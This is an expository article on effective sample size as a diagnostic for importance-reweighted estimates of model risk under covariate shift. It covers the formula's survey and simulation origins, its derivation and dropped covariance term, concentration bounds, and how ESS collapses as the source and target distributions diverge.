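# Effective sample size as a test of reweighted estimates under distribution shift

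## Reweighting source data and the effective sample size

Effective sample size (ESS) converts a set of unequal weights into a count of observations. An ESS of 360 for 1,000 weighted observations is usually taken to mean that they estimate an average about as precisely as 360 equally weighted observations would. Survey statisticians arrived at the idea in the 1960s, and people who run simulations arrived at it again in the 1990s. Machine learning researchers now use ESS to check estimates of how well a model will do in one population when those estimates are made with data from another. They treat a high ESS as a reason to trust the estimate and a low ESS as a warning.

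### Covariate shift and the importance weight

Distribution shift occurs when the data come from one distribution, the source Q, and the question concerns another, the target P. For example, a hospital might buy a model for predicting which patients will deteriorate that the developers tested on another hospital's patients. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives clinical prediction as one example, since patient populations and measurement practices vary between hospitals. Another is image recognition, where surroundings and camera sensors vary while the objects in the pictures stay the same.

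Their examples illustrate covariate shift, a comparatively tractable kind of shift in which the inputs (the covariates) have different distributions in source and target, but the distribution of the label given the input is the same. A patient with a given age, test results and history has the same risk in either hospital, and only the proportions of such patients differ. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable because the analyst typically has labelled observations only from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. If the labels could change arbitrarily, the analyst could learn nothing about the target's labels from the source data.

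The quantity to estimate is the model's risk on the target, meaning its average loss there. A loss is a number for how wrong one prediction is: 1 for a misclassification and 0 for a correct answer, say, or the squared error of a forecast. To get from the source to the target, give each observation an importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is how many times likelier its input x is in the target than in the source. Write ℓ(x) for the model's average loss on inputs of kind x. Then

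R = ∫ ℓ(x) p(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = E_Q[w(x) · L]

so the target risk R equals the average of weight times loss over the source. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, derive it in the same few steps. The identity is exact, and it rests on two conditions. One is the covariate shift assumption itself: ℓ(x) has to be the same function in source and target, or the right-hand side measures something else. The other concerns support, the region where a distribution has positive probability. The source's support must cover the target's, because no weight can make up for inputs that the source never produces.

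The use of this ratio to correct for covariate shift goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on fitting models, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira showed that when the model has the wrong form, the best weight for each observation in large samples is the density of its inputs in the population divided by their density in the sample. The same weighting was already familiar from sample surveys.

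To illustrate the identity, suppose that cases are either common or rare, and that the source has far fewer rare cases than the target.

| | Common cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the target | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Model's error rate | 10% | 40% |

The model's error rate is 13% on the source (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40) and 25% on the target. Reweighting the source data gives the same target error rate (0.9 × 0.556 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.25).

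### Two ways to average

In practice the analyst has n observations and not the whole source distribution, and there are two usual ways to turn them into an estimate. The plain reweighted estimate divides by the number of observations; the self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights:

plain: (1/n) Σ wᵢLᵢ

self-normalised: Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The average weight under the source is exactly 1, so in a large sample the weights add up to roughly n and the plain and self-normalised estimates nearly agree. In a given sample they can differ noticeably. Suppose 1,000 draws from the source contain 120 rare cases instead of the expected 100, and the model is wrong on exactly 10% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones. The plain estimate is 0.289. The weights add up to 1,089, and dividing by this sum instead of 1,000 partly corrects for the extra rare cases. The self-normalised estimate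 is therefore 0.265, closer to the true 0.25.

Dividing by the sum of the weights does not always improve the estimate. If the loss is instead 0.9 for every common case and 0.1 for every rare case, weight times loss is 0.5 for each observation, so the plain estimate equals the target risk of 0.5 in every possible sample. The self-normalised estimate is 0.459 in the sample with 120 rare cases. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that neither estimate has the smaller variance in general.

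The two estimates also differ in bias. The plain estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the weights are correct. The self-normalised estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is slightly biased, by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. Its random error shrinks only like 1/√n, so the bias soon stops mattering, though it may be substantial in a small sample. In practice, the self-normalised estimate is useful because it needs the weights only up to a constant factor, so it is enough to know that one input is nine times as over-represented as another.

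Both estimates can go wrong because of the weights, which analysts usually have to estimate. In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) split the error of a reweighted estimate into a bias from inaccurate weights, which more data will not remove unless the weights improve, and a random fluctuation that depends on how much the weighted losses vary. ESS concerns the fluctuation. If a few of the several hundred observations have very large weights, they largely determine the average.

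### The formula

For weights w₁, …, wₙ,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

and relative ESS is ESS divided by n. (Usage varies. Maia Polo and Vicente, for instance, give the name "effective sample size" to the relative version, so that their values run up to 1 and not up to n.) Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes the top and the bottom by the same factor, so ESS, like the self-normalised estimate, needs only relative weights.

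Some special cases make the formula easier to read. With n equal weights, ESS is n. With k equal weights and zeros for the rest, it is k. With a single observation holding all the weight, it is 1. These extremes are also the limits. Expanding (Σ wᵢ)² gives Σ wᵢ² plus a lot of cross-products, none of them negative, so the ratio cannot fall below 1. For the upper limit, let m be the mean of the weights and s² their variance. Then Σ wᵢ = nm and Σ wᵢ² = n(m² + s²), and substituting these gives

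ESS = n / (1 + s²/m²) = n / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. A square cannot be negative, so ESS cannot exceed n. The second form also makes plain what ESS measures, which is how uneven the weights are and nothing else. The losses do not enter.

In the example with 900 common and 100 rare observations, each group's weights add up to 500, so the total is 1,000. The squared weights add up to 278 for the common cases and 2,500 for the rare ones, or 2,778 in all. ESS is therefore 1,000²/2,778 = 360, and relative ESS is 0.36. The other form gives the same ESS, because the weights have mean 1 and variance 1.778, and 1,000/2.778 = 360. The rare cases are a tenth of the sample but account for nine tenths of the sum of squares. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would raise ESS to 3,600 and leave relative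 ESS unchanged.

The effective sample size formula divides by the sum of squared weights because that sum appears in the variance of a weighted average. Suppose the weights are fixed and the losses are independent, all with variance σ². The weighted average then has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², which equals σ²/ESS. In the example, this is exactly the variance of an ordinary average of 360 losses, and the standard error is 1.67 times what 1,000 equally weighted observations would give. Real importance weights depend on the same inputs that make some losses large and others small, so for them the formula is an approximation.

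### Surveys and simulations

The formula has two origins. The older is in survey statistics, in the work of Leslie Kish and his book *Survey Sampling* (1965). Surveys often sample some groups more heavily than others and then weight each respondent by the reciprocal of their chance of selection. Kish's design effect is the variance of a statistic under the survey's actual design, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For unequal weights, Kish approximated it by 1 plus the relative variance of the weights, or 1 + CV², as Spencer (2000) recounts in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*. Dividing n by this quantity gives the ESS. In the 90/10 example, the design effect is 2.78.

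Kish's approximation assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with the variable of interest. Spencer points out that when this holds, an unweighted estimate would do as well or better, so the formula is most reliable when there is no need to reweight. Under covariate shift, people reweight because they suspect that the model does worse (or better) on inputs that the source under-represents, as it does on the rare cases above. Spencer derived a version of the design effect that allows for correlation, but it requires knowing something about the outcome as well as the weights.

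Unequal weights can also be deliberate. In a business survey, figures may vary far more in some industries than in others, and sampling those industries more heavily can reduce the variance of the estimate. Partly because of such cases, *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* cautions that Kish's measure is informative only under special circumstances, a limitation Kish acknowledged in 1992.

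Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that Kish's formula concerns variance alone, while the main purpose of weighting is to remove bias. With equal weights on the 1,000 source observations, ESS is 1,000 and the raw error rate has a standard error of about 0.011, but it is centred on 0.13 when the true value is 0.25. The self-normalised estimate has a standard error of about 0.026, more than twice as large, but is centred very nearly on the true value. The drop in ESS from 1,000 to 360 reflects the variance added by correcting the bias. Whether that added variance is worth accepting depends on the size of the bias, which ESS does not measure.

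Reweighting's other origin is importance sampling, which estimates averages under a distribution that is hard to simulate from by drawing from an easier distribution and weighting the draws. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that machine learning uses much the same procedure under the name importance weighting. Someone running a simulation can choose a better source distribution after seeing a low ESS, but someone working with a hospital's records has only the data the hospital happened to collect, which matters when ESS is used as a warning signal.

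In a 1992 technical report at the University of Chicago, the statistician Augustine Kong defined the effective sample size of a self-normalised estimate as n times the variance of an ordinary average of n target draws, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate from n source draws. This is the number of target observations whose ordinary average would have the same variance as the reweighted estimate, and it depends on the quantity being averaged. For a model's risk it is the loss-specific ESS, and the same weights may work well for one loss and very badly for another. Since neither variance is usually available, Kong approximated the effective sample size by n/(1 + Var(w)), which does not depend on the loss. Replacing Var(w) with the sample's CV² gives the familiar formula. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of that last step and found only a 2010 blog post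 by Robert, one of the three. They estimate that thousands of publications use the formula.

More recent work draws on both Kish's work on surveys and importance sampling. *FOSSIL* (2025), a machine-learning paper on weighting small and imbalanced datasets, cites both as precedents for the formula.

### What a value ought to mean

Maia Polo and Vicente describe it as common wisdom that a small ESS hurts a model's performance on the target. Elvira and colleagues report that people who run simulations commonly believe a high ESS does not guarantee a good estimate but a low one means the method is failing. They dispute the claim about low values.

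ESS can be misleading in both directions in this example. If the loss is 0.9 on common cases and 0.1 on rare ones, the plain estimate is exactly right in every sample, but ESS is still 360 out of 1,000 because the weights haven't changed. With the earlier error rates of 10% and 40%, a sample of only ten source observations has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no rare cases. All the weights are then 0.556, ESS is at its maximum of 10, and the self-normalised estimate is the error rate on common cases alone, around 10%, when the true target rate is 25%. A sample with nine common cases and one rare one has an ESS of only 3.6, even though it includes cases from both halves of the target.

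Contrived cases like these show that the test can err, but not how often or by how much it errs with the shifts and losses that come up in practice. A rule of thumb may still be useful despite a few counterexamples. The evidence has to establish whether a low ESS means that the reweighted estimate is unreliable, and whether a high ESS means that it is reliable.

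## Deriving the formula, and what the derivation drops

Kong's definition of effective sample size depends on the losses, but the commonly used formula contains only the weights. The losses drop out during the derivation, which makes several approximations. Most of them cause little error in a large sample, but one can make the result wrong by a factor of two or more in ordinary cases.

### The quantity to approximate

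In symbols, the definition sets the ordinary average loss of n target observations against the self-normalised estimate from n source observations:

loss-specific ESS = n × Var(direct average) / Var(self-normalised estimate)

The variance of the direct average is Var_P(L)/n, where L is the loss on one observation, but the analyst has no labelled target data to estimate Var_P(L). The variance of the self-normalised estimate seldom has an exact expression. Authors therefore tend to state the ratio of the two variances and then compute a different quantity. For example, *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training decision-making policies, introduces ESS as a ratio of variances and then substitutes the formula that uses only the weights.

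### From two variances to the weights

Elvira and colleagues derive the formula from Kong's ratio in full, including the steps Kong left out. The derivation starts by ignoring bias. A fair comparison with direct sampling would use the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Kong's ratio uses only the variance, which makes the self-normalised estimate look a little better than it is. This hardly matters in a large sample, because the bias shrinks faster than the random error.

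We can gauge the size of this omission with the earlier example, in which rare cases are 10% of the source and half of the target. Suppose a model is never wrong on common cases and is wrong on 40% of rare ones, so the target risk is 0.2. With only ten source observations, the self-normalised estimate averages 0.154. This bias is sizeable, but the estimate's standard deviation is 0.23, so the squared bias adds only about 4% to the variance. With 1,000 observations, the bias is about 0.0004 and the standard error is 0.027. Elvira and colleagues are right that the omission could be dangerous when n is small and the weights are very uneven, but it has little effect in this example.

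Next comes the variance of the self-normalised estimate, which is the average of wL divided by the average of w. Both averages fluctuate from sample to sample. The delta method replaces the ratio by a straight-line approximation around the values the two averages tend to, R and 1, and gives

Var ≈ (1/n) [Var_Q(wL) + R² Var_Q(w) − 2R Cov_Q(w, wL)]

The last term is there because a sample with too many heavily weighted observations tends to inflate the top and the bottom of the ratio together, so that some of the error cancels. The bracket as a whole is the variance of w(L − R) under the source. Since w(L − R) averages zero there, its variance is E_Q[w²(L − R)²], and one of the two factors of w turns the source average into a target average:

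Var ≈ E_P[w(L − R)²] / n

Owen (2018) gives this large-sample variance in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, with the caveat that it is strictly the variance of an approximation to the estimate. For the ten observations above, it implies a standard deviation of 0.27, while the exact value is 0.23. The gap closes as n grows.

Had the derivation stopped here, ESS would still depend on the loss. Kong went on to apply the delta method a second time, to the term E_P[wL²] that appears when one multiplies out the variance. Expanding it around the target averages of w and L, and keeping terms up to second order, gives

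E_P[wL²] ≈ R² E_P[w] + Var_P(L) E_P[w] + 2R Cov_P(w, L)

After substitution nearly everything cancels. What remains is Var_P(L) × E_P[w] / n, the variance of direct sampling multiplied by the average weight under the target. That average weight equals E_Q[w²], which is 1 + Var_Q(w) because the weights average 1 under the source. Dividing one variance by the other removes Var_P(L), and with it the last trace of the loss:

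ESS ≈ n / (1 + Var_Q(w))

Kong's report ends at this point. The sample formula also has to allow for weights that the analyst knows only up to a constant factor, which means dividing E_Q[w²] by the square of the average weight. Replacing both with sample averages gives n × (mean of w)² / (mean of w²), which equals (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². Robert includes this step in *Effective sample size*, a blog post signed as Xi'an that he wrote in reply to readers who had emailed about the derivation in one of his textbooks.

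The last replacement has its own drawback, because a sample average of squared weights can include only the weights that were drawn. It also means that the sample formula can never return less than 1, even when the self-normalised estimate has infinite variance and the loss-specific ESS is 0. Elvira and colleagues regard this failure to detect an infinite variance as a major defect.

### The missing covariance

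In its second use of the delta method, the derivation discards the remainder

E_P[(w − E_P[w]) (L − R)²]

which is the covariance, under the target, between the weight and the squared distance of the loss from the target risk. Nothing else is lost at that step, because wL² is a simple product and its expansion ends there. Putting the covariance back gives

loss-specific ESS ≈ n / (E_P[w] + Cov_P(w, (L − R)²) / Var_P(L))

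The weights-only formula is right to first order exactly when w and (L − R)² are uncorrelated under the target. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explicitly assumes in its derivation that the squared deviation is unrelated to the weights. The formula overestimates the effective sample size when the losses vary more on inputs that the source under-represents, because the covariance is then positive, and underestimates it when they vary more on inputs that the source over-represents.

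Three models show how much this can matter. Each has a risk of 0.2 on the half-common, half-rare target and is evaluated on 1,000 source observations with weights of 0.556 and 5.

| Where the model errs | Error rate on common cases | Error rate on rare cases | ESS | Loss-specific ESS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on rare cases | 0% | 40% | 360 | 225 | 0.027 |
| Evenly | 20% | 20% | 360 | 360 | 0.021 |
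| Only on common cases | 40% | 0% | 360 | 900 | 0.013 |

For the model that errs only on rare cases, the squared deviation (L − R)² is 0.8² = 0.64 for an error and 0.2² = 0.04 for a correct answer. It averages 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28 among rare cases and is always 0.04 among common cases. The target average of w(L − R)² is then 0.5 × 5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.556 × 0.04 = 0.711. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives the standard error of 0.027. A single target observation has variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and 0.16/0.711 is 0.225, so the 1,000 source observations give the same precision as 225 from the target.

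The source sample suits the model that errs only on common cases. About 900 of 1,000 source observations are common, whereas a target sample of the same size would have only about 500, so the source estimates the loss on common cases more precisely than the target would. The rare cases carry large weights, but their losses hardly vary, so the weights add little variance to the estimate.

For a given shift, the formula's error is bounded. As a multiple of the direct variance, the large-sample variance is an average of w in which each observation counts in proportion to its squared deviation, so it lies between the smallest and largest weights. With weights of 0.556 and 5, the loss-specific ESS of 1,000 observations is therefore between 200 and 1,800 whatever the loss. It can exceed n. If the model is wrong on 10% of common cases and no rare ones, the loss-specific ESS is 1,487, while the usual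 formula gives 360 and cannot exceed 1,000 for any weights.

People who run simulations often choose the source to end up in this favourable region, which is why Elvira and colleagues object to the upper limit as well as the lower one. Owen, for example, simulated a ten-task software project to estimate the probability that it would take more than 70 days. Only 2 of 10,000 ordinary runs went over. Owen then made the four tasks that determine the finishing date four times longer on average, ran the simulation 200,000 times and reweighted the results. The estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error about a hundredth of that. ESS was 7,470, under 4% of the runs, which is poor by most rules of thumb. Yet the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than ordinary simulation would have given, so for this question the weighted runs were as precise as about 240 million ordinary ones.

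Owen used the plain estimate there. A self-normalised estimate cannot reach such extremes, because its variance cannot approach zero even with the best choice of source. Still, a source can happen to over-represent the cases on which a model fails, and then a low ESS is a false alarm.

### One number for every question

Kong, Liu and Wong used the approximation in 1994 on a missing-data problem, and knew that it was loose. Elvira and colleagues quote them as saying that there is "no guarantee" that the remainder is negligible, but that the result is nice because it does not involve the function being averaged. Leaving the function out is useful in the setting they had in mind, where a statistician may compute dozens of means, spreads and probabilities from one weighted sample and it helps to have one figure that describes the sample. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* also drops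 the function because it differs from one application to the next.

The formula may also have a use for which the loss doesn't matter. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, found that it differs substantially from the ratio of variances in many situations but generally performs well in practice. Much of that practice is particle filtering, in which a program tracks a changing quantity with a set of weighted guesses and redraws the set when a few guesses hold most of the weight. Martino and colleagues suggest that the formula works there because it measures how far the weights are from being equal. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, their Euclidean distance from n equal weights is √(1/ESS − 1/n). This distance matters more for deciding when to redraw than the error of any particular average does.

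Model evaluation is different in that there is usually one loss, and the analyst has already observed it for every source observation. Writing R̂ for the self-normalised estimate, one can put the sample in place of the unknown averages:

standard error ≈ √(Σ wᵢ²(Lᵢ − R̂)²) / Σ wᵢ

loss-specific ESS ≈ Σ wᵢ × Σ wᵢ(Lᵢ − R̂)² / Σ wᵢ²(Lᵢ − R̂)²

On a source sample with exactly 900 common and 100 rare cases, and errors in the expected proportions, the second expression gives 225, 360 and 900 for the models in the table. Computing it takes one more pass over numbers already in memory. Elvira and colleagues make the same objection to the weights-only version, that estimates involving the function take no more computation than the original average. They mention the bootstrap (recomputing the estimate on resampled data) as another option.

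Their own suggestion for a function-specific ESS is less suitable for error rates. It multiplies each weight by the absolute value of the function and then applies the usual formula. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, correct answers drop out and the result is a weighted count of errors, which is 40 for the model that errs only on rare cases, 72 for the one that errs evenly and 360 for the one that errs only on common cases. These figures rank the models correctly, but they aren't numbers of target observations, because 1,000 unweighted observations from the target itself, including 200 errors, would give a figure of 200.

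Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, give similar advice about Pareto k-hat, a diagnostic that estimates how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. They recommend computing it both for the weights alone and for the weights multiplied by the function of interest.

The weights-only ESS is useful even when the losses are available. Under covariate shift the weights depend only on the inputs, so the analyst can compute it before running the model or paying for any labels. It also remains usable when the sample happens to contain no errors, unlike the loss-specific ESS. With 50 source observations, the model that errs only on rare cases has a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of making no errors. The estimated risk and its estimated standard error are then both 0, so the loss-specific ESS is 0 divided by 0. If three of the 50 observations are rare cases, which is typical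 of samples with no errors, the weights-only ESS is 19, which suggests that the data are thin. The loss-specific standard error therefore describes precision better when the sample contains a good number of heavily weighted errors and correct answers, but the weights-only ESS is worth reporting beside it when the sample does not.

The standard error depends on Var_P(L) as well as on the ESS, so even a perfectly accurate ESS is not an error bar. With an ESS of 360, the standard error is about 0.005 for a target risk of 1% and about 0.026 for a target risk of 50%. In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Dutta, Liu and Tang make the same point about a related problem, judging a decision policy from data logged under another policy. They note that the same weights can give estimates with different variances when the variance of the rewards changes, and that the weights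 are even less informative about methods that do not rely on importance weighting. They recommend reporting the width of a confidence interval and using simulations to check that such intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

### A bound with the effective sample size in it

The formula also appears in a guarantee that looks stronger than a rule of thumb and involves no approximation. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then

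Pr(error of the self-normalised estimate ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2 · ESS · t²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to sums of independent quantities that each stay within a known range. The probability that such a sum differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2t² / Σ cᵢ²), where cᵢ is the width of the i-th range. In the self-normalised estimate, observation i contributes its loss times wᵢ/Σw. For any loss between 0 and 1, cᵢ is therefore wᵢ/Σw, and Σ cᵢ² is exactly 1/ESS. With an ESS of 360, the bound gives an error below 0.072 with at least 95% probability.

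Hoeffding's inequality needs fixed ranges, so the derivation has to hold the weights fixed, and with them the inputs. Only the labels remain random. The guarantee therefore bounds the estimate's distance from the weighted average of ℓ(xᵢ) over the sampled inputs, and that average may be far from the target risk. If each input determines its label, as is nearly true when the task is to recognise objects in clear photographs, nothing is random once the inputs are fixed. The bound then holds trivially, and the estimate's entire error comes from which inputs were sampled.

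Suppose the shift is more extreme, with rare cases making up 1 in 1,000 of the source but still half of the target. If the model is wrong on 10% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, the target risk is 0.25. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no rare cases. When that happens, the weights are all equal, ESS is 1,000, and the bound gives a 95% margin of 0.043 around an estimate near 0.10. That margin is valid for the error rate on common cases, but it does not bound the target risk.

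If no weight exceeds some maximum M, the bound for the plain estimate can also account for the sampling of inputs. Each product wL then lies between 0 and M, and the bound becomes 2 exp(−2nt²/M²). In the 90/10 example M is 5, so n/M² = 40 replaces ESS, and the 95% margin grows from 0.072 to 0.21. This is very cautious, since the true standard errors in the table imply margins of about 0.05 at most. The 0.072 margin would have been wide enough there, though its derivation does not guarantee this.

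Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, attribute the problem to ESS being random, which makes it hard to get a finite-sample bound from it with the standard tools. They use the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a quantity by how much it changes when one replaces the observations one at a time with fresh ones. For outcomes between 0 and 1, this shows that the variance of the self-normalised estimate is at most the average of 1/ESS over all the samples one might have drawn. In the 1-in-1,000 example that average is about 0.15, which corresponds to an ESS of about 7, but one cannot tell this from a single sample whose ESS happens to be 1,000.

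The link between ESS and the variance is sound, but it holds for the average over possible samples, and an analyst sees only one. Kuzborskij and colleagues avoid this problem by working with logged decisions and assuming that the policy that made them is known. They repeatedly draw new actions from that policy for the same cases, recompute the weights each time, and use the results to compute a lower limit on how well the new policy would do. The limit allows separately for the bias of the self-normalised estimate and for the chance make-up of the cases. In their experiments, the resulting intervals were tighter than those of the main competing methods. The hospital in the earlier example has no such policy to draw from. It has only its patient records, and if a kind of patient is missing from them, it cannot detect this from the weights.

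## How effective sample size collapses as the distributions move apart

As a sample grows, its relative ESS converges to a limit that depends only on the source and target distributions. This limit, the population relative ESS, measures the gap between the distributions and can fall exponentially as they move apart. Most theorems about reweighted estimates depend on the population relative ESS, not on the ESS computed from one sample.

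### The limit

Relative ESS is (mean of w)² / (mean of w²), and we can take the weights to be exactly p/q, which have expected value 1 under the source. For independent draws, the strong law of large numbers implies that the numerator tends to 1 and the denominator to E_Q[w²] as the sample grows. If E_Q[w²] is finite, relative ESS therefore tends to 1/E_Q[w²]. Maia Polo and Vicente prove the result this way.

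As in the derivation of the formula, E_Q[w²] equals both E_P[w], the average weight of a target observation, and 1 plus the variance of the weights under the source. That variance is the χ² divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂, is the logarithm of E_Q[w²]. Hence

population relative ESS = 1/E_Q[w²] = 1/(1 + χ²(P‖Q)) = exp(−D₂(P‖Q))

In the 90/10 example, E_Q[w²] is 2.78 and D₂ is 1.02, which gives the 0.36 found earlier. The limit depends on the direction of the shift. With a half-and-half source and a target that has 10% rare cases, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the limit is 0.61. Down-weighting cases that are plentiful in the source reduces the effective sample size less than up-weighting cases that are scarce there.

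If E_Q[w²] is infinite, the average weight still tends to 1 but the average squared weight grows without bound, so relative ESS tends to 0.

### Two Gaussians

Suppose that an input has d coordinates, all independent and normal with standard deviation 1. Their means are 0 in the source and λ in the target. The weight is

w(x) = exp(λ Σxⱼ − dλ²/2)

Under the target, λ Σxⱼ is normal with mean dλ² and variance dλ². The average of the exponential of a normal variable is exp(mean + half the variance), which here is exp(1.5dλ²). Multiplying by exp(−dλ²/2) gives E_P[w] = exp(dλ²), so the population relative ESS is exp(−dλ²).

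A shift of half a standard deviation per coordinate (λ = 0.5) looks modest. With 10,000 source observations it has these effects:

| Coordinates d | Population relative ESS | Times 10,000 | Rough ESS of a typical sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 | 7,788 | 7,790 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 3,679 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 821 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.0067 | 67 | 190 |
| 40 | 0.000045 | 0.45 | 30 |

The sample formula has a minimum of 1, so it cannot give the 0.45 in the last row. A typical sample of 10,000 in 40 dimensions has an ESS of around 30, because it lacks the observations that would lower the figure. In that row, half of E_Q[w²] comes from inputs more than 6.3 standard deviations from the source mean in the direction of the shift, which occur about once in 8 billion draws from the source. The sample ESS therefore overestimates the population value when the two distributions are far apart. Raising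 the population value to 100 would take 2.2 million observations.

The formula for this collapse, often called the curse of dimension, depends on d only through dλ², the squared distance between the two means. A shift of 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates gives a relative ESS of 0.37, the same as a shift of 0.5 in each of four. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, makes the general point that the collapse happens because distributions tend to be further apart in higher dimensions, which is not the case in many applied problems.

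A difference in spread can do more damage than a difference in means. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give the formula for any two Gaussians. For a single input with equal means, source standard deviation 1 and target standard deviation s, it reduces to

population relative ESS = s√(2 − s²) if s² < 2, and 0 otherwise

This is 0.90 for s = 1.2, 0.28 for s = 1.4 and 0 for s = 1.5. The drop to 0 is hard to detect from a sample. With s = 1.5, a typical sample of 10,000 has a relative ESS slightly below 0.5, which declines so slowly with n that an analyst would probably think it was stable.

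*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) describes a more extreme version in which the source has standard deviation 1 and the target 10. Both have the same centre, but the most extreme of n source draws lies about √(2 log n) from it, where its weight is of order n^0.99, so a few points outweigh all the others. The paper also reports results for classifiers trained on weighted data from two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians. When the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, the test error was still near 50% with 5,000 training points. When it was 0.75 times the target's, just above the threshold of 0.71 at which E_Q[w²] becomes finite, learning succeeded fairly quickly.

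### Adding and removing input features

An extra input feature can never raise the population relative ESS. Write an input as (x₁, x₂), where x₂ is the new feature. The weight factorises into the weight for x₁ and the weight for x₂ given x₁, so

E_P[w(x₁, x₂)] = E_P[ w(x₁) · E_P[w(x₂|x₁) | x₁] ]

The inner average is 1 plus the χ² divergence between the target and source distributions of x₂ given that x₁. It is therefore at least 1, so E_P[w(x₁, x₂)] is at least E_P[w(x₁)]. Maia Polo and Vicente prove the inequality this way. The two expectations are equal only if the new feature, given the old ones, has the same distribution in source and target.

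Suppose that in the 90/10 example the analyst also weights by which of two scanners took each image, and that the first took 80% of images in the source and 20% in the target, for common and rare cases alike. The scanner has no effect on the model's errors. The scanner shift alone gives E_Q[w²] = 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 = 3.25. Because the scanner is independent of case type, the two values of E_Q[w²] multiply, so the total rises from 2.78 to 9.03 and the ESS of 1,000 observations falls from 360 to 111. This is a real loss of precision, because the large-sample variance of the reweighted estimate also rises by a factor of 3.25, and weighting by scanner corrects no bias.

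Leaving the scanner out of the weights restores the ESS to 360. Keeping the scanner but leaving out the distinction between common and rare cases also raises the ESS, from 111 to 308. The estimate then tends to 13%, the source error rate, although the true target error rate is 25%. Because the ESS rises in both cases, it can't be used to tell which omission made the estimate wrong.

Maia Polo and Vicente extend the proof from dropping features to any linear reduction. A matrix that maps d coordinates to fewer can be made invertible by adding rows. The invertible map leaves D₂ unchanged, and discarding the added coordinates cannot increase it. In their Gaussian example, the label depends only on the first coordinate, so weighting on that coordinate would be enough. With 10,000 observations in 40 dimensions, this would raise the population ESS from 0.45 to 7,788.

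In practice the analyst uses data to choose the reduction. The theorem still holds if the choice is independent of the observations the reduction is applied to, for instance because it was made on a separate portion of the data. But the theorem guarantees only a higher ESS. Maia Polo and Vicente point out that principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, may discard information about the label. They add that covariate shift may no longer hold after the reduction, because if a discarded feature affects the label and its distribution has shifted, the distribution of the label given the remaining features differs between source and target. They prefer methods that choose features for their relation to the label, and they use one in their experiments on real datasets. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats the same trade-off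 for learned representations, where ignoring relevant shift causes bias and weighting irrelevant shift inflates the risk.

### Guarantees that depend on the limit

The earlier bound containing the sample ESS held the inputs fixed. Cortes and colleagues have one that allows for the sampling of inputs, and the population value takes the place of the sample ESS. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

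R ≤ plain estimate + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_Q[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

The bound comes from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the weighted losses as well as their range. Its last term depends on the data only through the population ESS, because E_Q[w²]/n is 1 divided by that ESS. For the 90/10 example with 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.010 + 0.129 = 0.139, compared with 0.19 from the corresponding one-sided bound that uses M alone. When rare cases are only 1 in 1,000 of the source, the margin exceeds 2, so the bound guarantees nothing for a loss that cannot exceed 1. This is correct, since such a sample may well contain no rare cases.

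Many pairs of distributions have no largest weight. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post on the paper, uses two Gaussians with means 0 and 0.05 to illustrate this. Hardly anyone could tell them apart, yet the weights grow without limit far out in the tail. E_Q[w²] is only 1.0025, because both distributions hardly ever produce inputs there. For such cases Cortes and colleagues prove a second bound, which covers every model h in a class at once. Maia Polo and Vicente restate it in terms of ESS:

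R(h) ≤ plain estimate for h + (2^(5/4) / √(population relative ESS)) × [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

Here k is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The power is 3/8 instead of the usual 1/2 partly for convenience, because the proof replaces an expression containing a logarithm with a simpler, slightly larger one.

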